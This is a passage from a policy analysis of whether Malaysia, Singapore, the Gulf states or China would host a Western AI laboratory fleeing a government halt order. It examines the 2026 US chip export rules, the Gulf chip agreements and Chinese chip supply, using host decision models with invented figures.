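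The listing came at least 22 months after the investigation began, and more than two years after if it began early in 2024. In 22 months a project with 100,000 H100s could complete four of the 145-day training runs in the earlier example. Politics may explain some of the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that the Commerce Department had not acted, and the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, Washington had held back more than 100 other listings to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. A host could reasonably conclude that punishment is uncertain until a case becomes embarrassing, and can then come within weeks.

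### The rule of November 2026

The new chip rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) announced that the rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule for BIS to issue.

The first part concerns where the chips are going. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which Washington considers to have a raised risk of diversion. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, but the supplier must send BIS a monthly report on what it shipped and to whom. (The rule's separate terms for the United Arab Emirates appear in Holland & Knight's *Controls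 In The Cloud* (2026) and belong with the Gulf agreements discussed next.)

BIS will judge each licence application partly on the country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). A host that sheltered an unwelcome project could therefore lose licences for all its data centres, even if Washington announced no sanctions.

The second part applies worldwide and concerns who uses the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, the American measure of chip power, to companies based in China, Macau or some twenty other places under US arms embargoes. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 of them, close to the smallest cluster in the earlier training example. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, each with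 72 chips, would exceed it, according to National Law Review. The capacity of separate sites is added together if they share work as a single system.

The rule also covers indirect customers, such as a company in a third country that trains models for a Chinese one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chip sellers must check the data centre's customers and those customers' owners. If the data centre will not provide this information, the law presumes the seller knew of a forbidden use. Computing power used only to recommend products or content, as an online shop does, is exempt if the supplier reports it.

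These invented cases show how the two parts combine.

| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| H100s for a Malaysian company's data centre in Johor | Yes |
| H100s for an American cloud company's site in Johor, with no Chinese customers | No, but monthly reports |
| The same American site, renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes |
| A French data centre renting 500 H100s to a Chinese company | No, unless that company is the site's main user |
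| H100s for an American laboratory's site in Johor after the laboratory has moved its headquarters to Singapore | Yes |

Data centres already serving such companies above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips lawfully may need permission before it takes on a large Chinese customer.

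The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Import restrictions could hurt a host far beyond its data centres. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, helped by record exports of AI-related products, and a trade penalty could put some of those exports at risk. S, the cost of punishment in the host's decision rule, would then be much larger than the loss of some chips.

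The part of the rule that covers remote access may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, and Congress has not passed the bill. If a court agreed that BIS lacks this power, the rental market could reopen while the licences for the five countries stayed in place.

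### What replaced the 2025 diffusion rule

The November rule also formally repealed the "diffusion rule", which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. It would have sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could have bought advanced chips without limit, countries under arms embargoes would normally have got none, and most others would have had a default allowance of 790 million TPP each, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That allowance equals about 50,000 H100s, and a country that gave Washington security commitments could have had up to twice as many.

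Such an allowance would have made a large training run difficult in most countries without US approval. The new rule sets no national maximum. It relies on licences for five countries and, everywhere else, on checks of who uses the chips, so a new host outside the five could build up a large stock before anyone objected. BIS can add countries to the list, but chips already delivered would stay where they were.

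The 2025 rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, had also created an export control on the private weights of certain advanced models. The new rule removed that control, which would have required an American laboratory moving abroad to get a licence for those weights as well as for its chips. The US government can still restrict particular models by direct order, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, but only if it notices the move in time.

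### How Singapore and Malaysia replied

Singapore responded within a day. On 17 November its ministries said they were studying the rule and trying to secure "trusted access" to American chips for companies in Singapore, according to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that used Singapore to evade them. He also offered to help American officials carry out checks in Singapore and said the government knew "exactly" how data centres there were using their chips.

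Much of the cooperation Singapore offered was already its policy, and it hoped to get chips on better terms in return. A minister had told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls but expected companies to take them into account. Singapore had also already helped with the Megaspeed inspection. Teo spoke to the head of BIS on the day of Wong's remarks, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*.

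On 10 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign request. Three days later, his ministry said that it had cleared no company and was checking customs records for chips sent abroad. Malaysia has required permits to export American AI chips since July 2025.

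After the rule appeared, Johari told operators to follow American requirements if they wanted American chips. He said he had seen no documents showing that tenants had re-exported chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. A week later, Amir said, "We will comply." The government also promised to tell data centres not to host or lease space to the blacklisted companies.

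Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many chips they import. Johari announced this on 12 November, when Washington was widely expected to act but had not yet issued its rule. The disclosure requirement will apply only to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A data-centre bill should reach parliament in 2027.

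Malaysia will struggle to enforce any of this soon. Johari told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and he asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. An analyst at MBSB Research, a Malaysian brokerage, said that operators who only provide a building, power and cooling may know little about who uses the machines inside. If a foreign government asked Malaysia to close a project that had been ordered to halt but was working quietly through a tenant, Malaysia might be unable to find it even if it tried.

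The policy is also politically difficult. China was Malaysia's largest trading partner in 2025, with 17.7% of its trade. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports that an opposition member of parliament asked whether a trade agreement with the United States could force Malaysia to join American sanctions on China. One article of that agreement covers aligning Malaysia's policy with US export controls, so Malaysia had accepted some obligation in this area before the new rule.

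### Would they turn away a Western laboratory?

Both governments gave way within days, at least in what they said, although the rule threatened a large part of Malaysia's business. Their main reason was probably that a data centre with no supply of new chips gradually loses its customers, so a host that defied Washington would lose the income it was trying to protect. The earlier decision rule treated a host's income from its guest as separate from the harm from punishment, but a host that depends on American chips would lose much of that income if its supply were cut off.

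On financial grounds alone, a host could refuse a halted laboratory more easily than it could refuse the Chinese companies, because the laboratory would be only one tenant. The host could keep its other customers, including the American cloud companies that the new rule exempts. The exemption makes chips easier for American companies to get than for local rivals, so American companies may come to own more of the region's computing power, leaving less for a project under an American halt order.

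But the November episode tested whether the hosts would obey a chip control aimed at China, which they could do without expelling a laboratory or handing over its weights. A Western laboratory might offer a host early use of a powerful model, which hosts never got from chip rentals. The hosts also have yet to show that they will keep their promises, since the first real deadline is in February 2027.

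The exemption for American companies would let a laboratory equip a site in Johor without an individual licence for each purchase, as long as its headquarters remained in the United States. BIS would learn from the monthly reports what had arrived, and the laboratory would still be under American law and have to obey a halt order. If it moved its headquarters abroad to avoid such orders, it would need a licence for any further chips, and Washington would be unlikely to grant one.

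A halt order from another government would be harder to enforce. If Britain, for example, ordered a laboratory to stop and it moved to Malaysia, Britain could not withhold Nvidia's chips itself and would have to persuade Washington to do so. The November rule gives BIS no special power to act on another country's behalf.

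## Agreements between the Gulf monarchies and the United States

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are planning much larger data centres than Malaysia's, and their governments bargained with Washington for chips through companies they control. The terms are therefore good evidence of what the two states want and what they will give up to get it.

### What G42 gave up for American chips

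The UAE's main AI company is G42, in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

G42 used to work closely with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. The Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* that, while preparing for that deal, G42 agreed with the US government to stop working with China altogether in return for advanced American chips. American officials still worried that the technology would reach China, and Huawei still tried to sell its own AI chips to the UAE.

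Two of Abu Dhabi's government funds, ADIA and Mubadala, still invest in China, as the political economist June Park points out in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Abu Dhabi gave up Chinese technology in the company that needed American chips but kept its Chinese investments elsewhere, much as the tax havens of 2009 signed only as many treaties as the G20 demanded.

### The Stargate campus

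In May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it and American companies would help to run it. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion and agreed that the computing power would be "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. If Abu Dhabi rented part of the campus to a halted laboratory without American approval, it would break this promise.

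The campus's first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. At the rate in the earlier training example, 1 gigawatt could power about 700,000 H100s. The full campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE currently does, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

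Very little of this is running. In January 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, expected the first American chips within months and then 200 to 500 megawatts of new capacity every quarter, according to Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*. The first 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned campus, and by October they were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

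### Chip approvals that expire in April 2027

The United States first approved a large sale in November 2025, when it let G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each chip does the work of about two and a half H100s, 35,000 of them equal 87,500 H100s. That would be enough for either company to complete a serious training run, such as the 5×10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example, in about 165 days if it used all the chips only for that run.

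The United States also requires G42 to run its data centres under a compliance system that the Commerce Department approved, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025). Xiao described safeguards against diversion and unauthorised remote access.

In July 2026 Washington went much further. The new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the country into an export group with close American allies. It still required licences for advanced AI chips sent to the UAE, but exempted these recipients:

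| Recipient | Limit on the exemption |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No end date; excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Ends on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No end date; includes their subsidiaries |

To keep their exemption after April, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies or reapply for approval. The rule does not define an American company. It could mean one registered in the United States, one with a majority of American owners, or one with a separate American board for its most sensitive work, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that Emirati officials have indicated G42 plans to become mostly American-owned. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without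 restructuring.

If G42 became an American company, it would hurt one of its main products, "sovereign AI", with which it promises foreign governments that they will keep legal and political control of their data. American police with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the data is stored. An American order to halt an AI project could apply to G42's operations abroad in the same way. Abu Dhabi would then have to host a fleeing project through another company or a government agency.

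According to Holland & Knight, the chip rule of November 2026 again requires a licence for chips sent to the UAE unless every party is on a pre-approved list, presumably the July list with any later additions. Any company headquartered in the United States is exempt in Malaysia or Singapore, but in the UAE it must also be on the list. Anthropic was not on the July list. A laboratory that fled to Abu Dhabi and formed a new company there would have to ask the US Commerce Department for approval.

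### Humain and Saudi Arabia's weaker position

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and develop AI. Humain wanted 400,000 chips over four years, and its first approval covered about 9% of them (Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*). By the end of 2025 it had received its first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips.

Saudi Arabia's approval is also less secure than the UAE's, because it rests on a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, while the UAE's status is written into the export rules. Park suggests several reasons for the difference. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a designation it shares only with India, and an American export-control officer works there. Neither country has broken completely with China, and Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia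 since 2023.

Much of the computing power planned in Saudi Arabia is for American companies. Amazon's cloud business plans to run up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, and xAI is planning data centres with Humain, including one of more than 500 megawatts, according to أموال's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. Humain's latest plan with Nvidia is for 84 megawatts, of which 50 are reserved for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

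Humain also led a $900 million investment in Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models. Luma agreed to move some of its computing to Saudi Arabia and opened a regional headquarters there. The deal shows how a rich host can attract an AI company by offering both money and chips, although Luma was not fleeing regulation and the computing was for running finished models.

Qatar, whose sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, has so far been more important as a source of money than of computing power. It also hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, so it would take a similar risk by defying Washington.

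### Data embassies

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment. It is unclear whether the kingdom has since enacted it. The draft would let a data centre on Saudi soil operate under foreign law, in three ways:

- a foreign government could run a data centre for its own use, under a treaty with Saudi Arabia;
- a company could run one under a foreign state's law, also by agreement between the two governments;
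- a Saudi provider could store customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the kingdom had approved.

The first of these resembles Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its most important government databases in a data centre there, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. Both countries belong to the European Union and NATO, and no other government has an obvious reason to object. The arrangement shows that a host will accept a room it cannot inspect, but not that it would do so if another state were trying to stop the project.

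A data embassy would normally be the opposite of a compute haven, because it extends the home state's law abroad. If a data centre in Riyadh were under American law, an American halt order would apply inside it. The draft could help a fleeing project only if the data centre were under the law of a third country that had no halt of its own. Saudi Arabia could then claim that the work was another government's responsibility. But the chips would still be subject to American export controls, and the United States could punish both countries.

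### What the Gulf states want from AI

The most obvious motive is income after oil. Xiao has described AI services as a possible export business for the UAE (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*). In *The New AI Corridor*, the law firm Morgan Lewis credits the Gulf with plentiful energy, government money and a willingness to invest heavily. It is less sure about customers, and thinks early demand may come mainly from governments and businesses in the region. A state that had built more computing capacity than it could rent out would be keener to host a fleeing laboratory.

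The Gulf states also want to use AI in their own industries. In November 2026 the UAE's state oil company, ADNOC, announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI to plan production and assess oil fields, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ADNOC already had a system based on a 70-billion-parameter model, which draws on more than 50 years of company data. Humain has an Arabic model, ALLaM. Both are much less ambitious than frontier models. A laboratory that brought its weights and researchers could give a Gulf state a frontier model, which it has not managed to build itself. That would raise K in the host's decision rule.

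The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Abu Dhabi's AI fund, MGX, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Democrats call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Whatever influence the deal has had on chip policy, Abu Dhabi has spent heavily on its relationship with Washington and would put that relationship at risk by sheltering a halted laboratory.

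### Iranian attacks on data centres

In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The best evidence is from Amazon, which said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its damaged UAE zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck the Bahrain site and claimed that it supported American military intelligence.

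Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared in March that sites in the region linked to 18 American technology companies were legitimate targets, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图*, 2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE and showed it on a map. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked (NDTV Profit, *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*). There are no reports of a hit on Stargate, and an executive at a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano that work there never stopped.

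The UAE is now likely to spread the campus over several sites, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are also considering air defences and underground buildings. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the revised plan or what it would cost (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026). Spreading out the campus would still allow a large training run, since one site of a few hundred megawatts would be enough.

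The war made the UAE and the United States more dependent on each other. The UAE's air defences use American interceptors, which it needs to replace as it fires them. Emirati forces, in turn, carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and shot down hundreds of missiles, and the July chip rule cites the country's role in the war. The United States would therefore hurt its own interests by withdrawing its protection while the war continued, and Abu Dhabi would know this.

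American companies in the Gulf also attract attacks, so some Emirati officials may come to see the partnership as a danger. Sheltering a laboratory that had broken with Washington would not obviously make the Emirates safer. Iran might leave the laboratory alone, but the laboratory would need protection just when its host was quarrelling with the United States, the host's main supplier of air defences.

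### If a halted laboratory offered to move to Abu Dhabi

If the US government ordered an American laboratory to stop training, and the laboratory offered to move to Abu Dhabi with its weights and some of its researchers, it would need chips that were already there. The American cloud companies, as well as OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate, would probably refuse to supply them. The laboratory would then have to use machines belonging to G42 or the Emirati government.

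In the first week after a famous laboratory moved to Abu Dhabi, the US Commerce Department could stop chip deliveries to G42 and Core42 by publishing a notice withdrawing their approval. This would probably happen much faster than the blacklisting of Megaspeed, because everyone would notice the move. American companies could also suspend software and cloud services that G42 and Emirati ministries use.

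Abu Dhabi could get something in return almost at once, because its own agencies could start using the laboratory's latest model.

In the first month, Washington could target Emirati property in the United States. Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. MGX's shares in American AI laboratories are worth far more. American presidents have emergency powers to freeze foreign assets, though using them against a wartime partner would frighten other foreign investors. Failed chips would start to accumulate in Abu Dhabi, with no new ones to replace them.

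If Abu Dhabi had 1% of the world's AI computing power and received no more, its share would fall to about 0.3% in a year at the recent rate of global growth, and much of the campus would stand empty. The United States could also slow deliveries of interceptors or end the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner. These measures would be the most frightening, but probably also the least likely while American forces were using Emirati bases.

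The earlier decision rule had a single punishment, S, with a single probability, q. Abu Dhabi would face several, so it should accept only if

R + K − D > q₁S₁ + q₂S₂ + q₃S₃

where the numbers stand for chips and cloud services, property in the United States, and defence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year without American chips and cloud services would cost $20 billion and has a 90% chance of happening. Losing the property would also cost $20 billion, with a 40% chance, and losing American protection would cost $40 billion, with a 10% chance. The expected losses are $18 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion. If the laboratory is worth $8 billion to Abu Dhabi, after subtracting the danger from its AI, the offer is nowhere near good enough.

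| Situation | Chips and cloud | Property | Defence | Total expected loss | Answer if the gain is $8bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $18bn | $8bn | $4bn | $30bn | Refuse |
| Chinese chips cover half of the loss | $9bn | $8bn | $4bn | $21bn | Refuse |
| A divided US government halves every probability | $9bn | $4bn | $2bn | $15bn | Refuse |
| American chips and services have already stopped | $0 | $8bn | $4bn | $12bn | Refuse |
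| They have stopped, and the US government is divided | $0 | $4bn | $2bn | $6bn | Accept |

On these figures, no single change is enough. A lapse in American supply makes the largest difference. If Washington let G42's approval expire in April 2027 and then refused new chips, it would lose much of its hold over the company, because it could no longer threaten to cut off supply. The laboratory would also be worth less to a host with no new chips, so the last row applies only if Abu Dhabi already had enough of them.

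A Chinese substitute would help only if China had chips to spare and Emirati engineers could train frontier models on them. It would also bring new demands from Beijing. A divided American government seems more likely. Congress or the courts might oppose the halt, or the president might not want to punish a close partner over an order from one of his own departments. The directive to Anthropic lasted only 18 days, so Abu Dhabi might reasonably expect the next one to be short too.

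MGX's investments give Abu Dhabi another reason to wait before accepting the laboratory, because a halt would reduce the value of its shares. It could lobby Washington to lift the order, with help from Microsoft and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm that also owns part of G42. If the lobbying worked, Abu Dhabi would save its investment without risking its chips. I expect it would try this first, and refuse the laboratory if Washington held firm.

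### Whether the deals bind the Gulf or prepare it to defect

Those who argue that the deals bind the Gulf to Washington point out that American companies supply the chips and most of the software, and will run much of the computing capacity. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the American cloud companies. He doubts that even a change of control in Congress would reverse their cooperation. Every new data centre also gives the Gulf states more to lose if chip deliveries stop.

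But the deals also give the Gulf states power stations, grid connections, trained engineers and, once delivered, chips that Washington could not easily take back after a quarrel. Soliman himself expects the Gulf to gain autonomy over time from open-source models, cheap energy and its own capital. A state with several hundred thousand chips could finish a long training run before the lack of new ones mattered much.

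The first reading fits the present better. In late 2026 Stargate's first 200 megawatts were only nearing completion, and the UAE was at war and relying on American interceptors. The second reading could become more convincing around the end of the decade, if the campus is built and the Gulf states own and operate a large part of it. The July rule already allows Emirati government agencies to buy advanced chips without a licence, and this permission has no end date. Large purchases by those agencies would be a more worrying sign than another data centre run by Microsoft or Oracle.

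## Policy and supply records on China as a host for a Western laboratory

China might appeal to a Western laboratory that wanted to defy a halt order. It makes its own AI chips, its laboratories train models close to the frontier, and Washington could not cripple its data centres by withdrawing one approval, as it could G42's. But Chinese AI companies are short of chips themselves, and their government is bargaining with Washington over export controls.

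### Why Beijing might want a Western laboratory

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A famous American laboratory that arrived with its model weights would advance that plan and embarrass Washington. It might also give China something to offer abroad. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

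However, Chinese policy favours domestic companies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a drive for technological self-reliance in which China restricts foreign firms' access to its market as its own firms catch up. A foreign laboratory could expect to be welcome for as long as it had expertise that Chinese firms lacked.

Goel reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that a model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026 almost matched the best American models. As that gap narrows, a Western laboratory adds less to K, the strategic value in the host's decision rule. K would be much larger if the laboratory had an unreleased model well ahead of anything China could build.

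China has more experience recruiting individuals than taking in whole companies. From 2008 its Thousand Talents programme offered scientists abroad high pay and research funding, and since October 2025 a new visa has let young scientists and engineers come without a job offer. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 28% of leading AI researchers worked in China in 2022, up from 11% in 2019, but many of those researchers had never left, so the increase does not measure how many returned. Those who do return usually know the language and have family there, so their choices are weak evidence of what an American team would do.

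### Whether a newcomer would get chips

The United States used to refuse almost all sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that policy in January with case-by-case decisions for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has more memory. The seller must show that the sale would not delay American customers' orders, and it may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. Sales to Chinese-owned data centres outside China still face a presumption of refusal.

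In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data showing that the US had approved 879,000 AI chips for export to China, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Most of those chips had not arrived, so the figure does not necessarily contradict Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler, who told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

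| Period | Event | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Companies applied for licences | 3.4 million |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Washington approved | 879,000 |
| By May | Nvidia had delivered H200s | None |
| By mid-July | Nvidia had delivered H200s | "Very few" |
| By August | ByteDance and Tencent had received H200s | About 20,000 |
| By November | Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China | No total published |

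The 20,000 chips are about 2% of the number approved. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* cites the *Financial Times* for the 20,000 figure. Even if all these chips were used together, they would need about two years to complete the 5×10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no revenue from sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

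Beijing caused much of the delay. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has to approve each purchase and wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. Regulators suggested Hong Kong, which could not power them. Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mostly for Chinese customers, and they would need about 625 megawatts. Hong Kong's 47 data centres have about 581 megawatts in total. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who thought Beijing wanted only to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

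Chinese chips are scarce too. DeepSeek reportedly asked for 200,000 of Huawei's AI chips and got 16,000, out of about 750,000 that Huawei was making in 2026. These figures come from an unconfirmed leaked transcript cited in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Output seems to have grown, since John Moolenaar, an American congressman, expected Huawei to make only 200,000 of an earlier chip in 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported in *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. He also predicted that Huawei's next chip would be a step backwards if only Chinese factories made it, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. Moolenaar was arguing that export controls worked, so he had a reason to stress Huawei's weaknesses.

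If DeepSeek, one of China's most admired AI companies, could get only 8% of the chips it wanted, a foreign newcomer would not get far by joining the queue. Beijing would have to take chips from Chinese companies and give them to the laboratory. Suppose, as a guess, that a Huawei chip does half the work of an H100 in training. Matching 100,000 H100s would then take 200,000 Huawei chips, more than a quarter of the reported output for 2026. For China, the host's decision rule needs another term, C, for the work its own companies would have to give up:

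R + K − D − C > q × S

The laboratory would also have to rewrite much of its training software. Chinese companies still train models mostly on Nvidia chips, although they increasingly run finished models on domestic ones. DeepSeek tried to train one of its models on Huawei chips and failed.

Renting American chips from a Chinese company would also be difficult. To get a licence for H200s, the seller must name remote users in China and certify that the buyer will keep out unauthorised ones. If the US government put the laboratory on the Entity List, a Chinese company that rented licensed chips to it would risk its own future supply.

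### Censorship, suspicion and money

Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment, register with regulators and ensure that its model's answers reflect "core socialist values". A Western model would need retraining to meet that standard. The rules would not stop a laboratory from training in China, because they do not cover models that stay inside a company or serve only foreigners, but they would shut it out of the Chinese market until it complied. China's proposed export limits could also make it hard to take a new model out of the country.

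Chinese security officials would probably suspect the laboratory's staff, especially Americans working beside a scarce national computing cluster. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover more kinds of documents and data. It already restricts travel by some of its own AI researchers, so foreign researchers could not be sure they would be allowed to leave.

Most Western staff would probably refuse to move to China. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence, and American equipment makers pulled staff out of Chinese plants within days. Those staff were obeying a rule about jobs they already had, whereas a halted laboratory would be asking its staff to break an order and move to the country that many American AI companies describe as their main rival.

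Moving to China would be easier for some researchers than for others. MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Many left China because they preferred to work in the United States, but a halt order would remove part of their reason for staying.

Since January 2025 a Treasury rule has barred American investors from putting new money into Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A frontier laboratory that moved its headquarters to Beijing would become such a company. The Chinese state could replace American investment, but it would then expect a say in how the laboratory was run.

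### What the AI talks are worth to Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, a phrase used in both official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Bessent outlined exchanges on testing advanced models before release and on preserving human control, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

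As announced, the agreements commit the two governments to talk but do not require them to turn away each other's developers. What counts as an "incident" is also unclear. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would include a stolen model. If it did, Washington might use the channel to demand the return of weights that a laboratory had taken to China in defiance of an order.

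The talks matter more to Beijing because they are part of a larger bargain. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai reports that trade negotiators were coordinating the AI talks, and predicts that the talks will cover export controls as well as the governance of models. A trade truce between China and the United States runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". Taking in an American laboratory would give officials in Washington who want more controls a strong new argument.

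China may also share the concern behind a halt. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen in November that AI should remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A text from Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that neither country would benefit if AI let small groups develop biological weapons.

But good relations have not brought China many chips. The United States issued its November chip rule just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that it would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. If Beijing concluded that the talks would never loosen the controls, it would have less to lose by sheltering a laboratory. China can also retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths and other minerals, which might make Washington hesitate to punish it.

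The laboratory would also have to worry that Beijing might offer in these negotiations to expel it in return for chips, as Mobutu expelled OTRAG, perhaps in return for aid.

### Three offers China could make

Short of taking in the whole laboratory, China could recruit a few of its researchers or help it rent computing power in a third country.

| Offer | What Beijing would gain | What it would cost Beijing |
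|---|---|---|
| Full shelter in China | A frontier model and the team that built it | Scarce chips and an open quarrel with Washington |
| Rented computing in a third country | Some influence over the project, and deniability | Foreign capacity that Chinese companies need |
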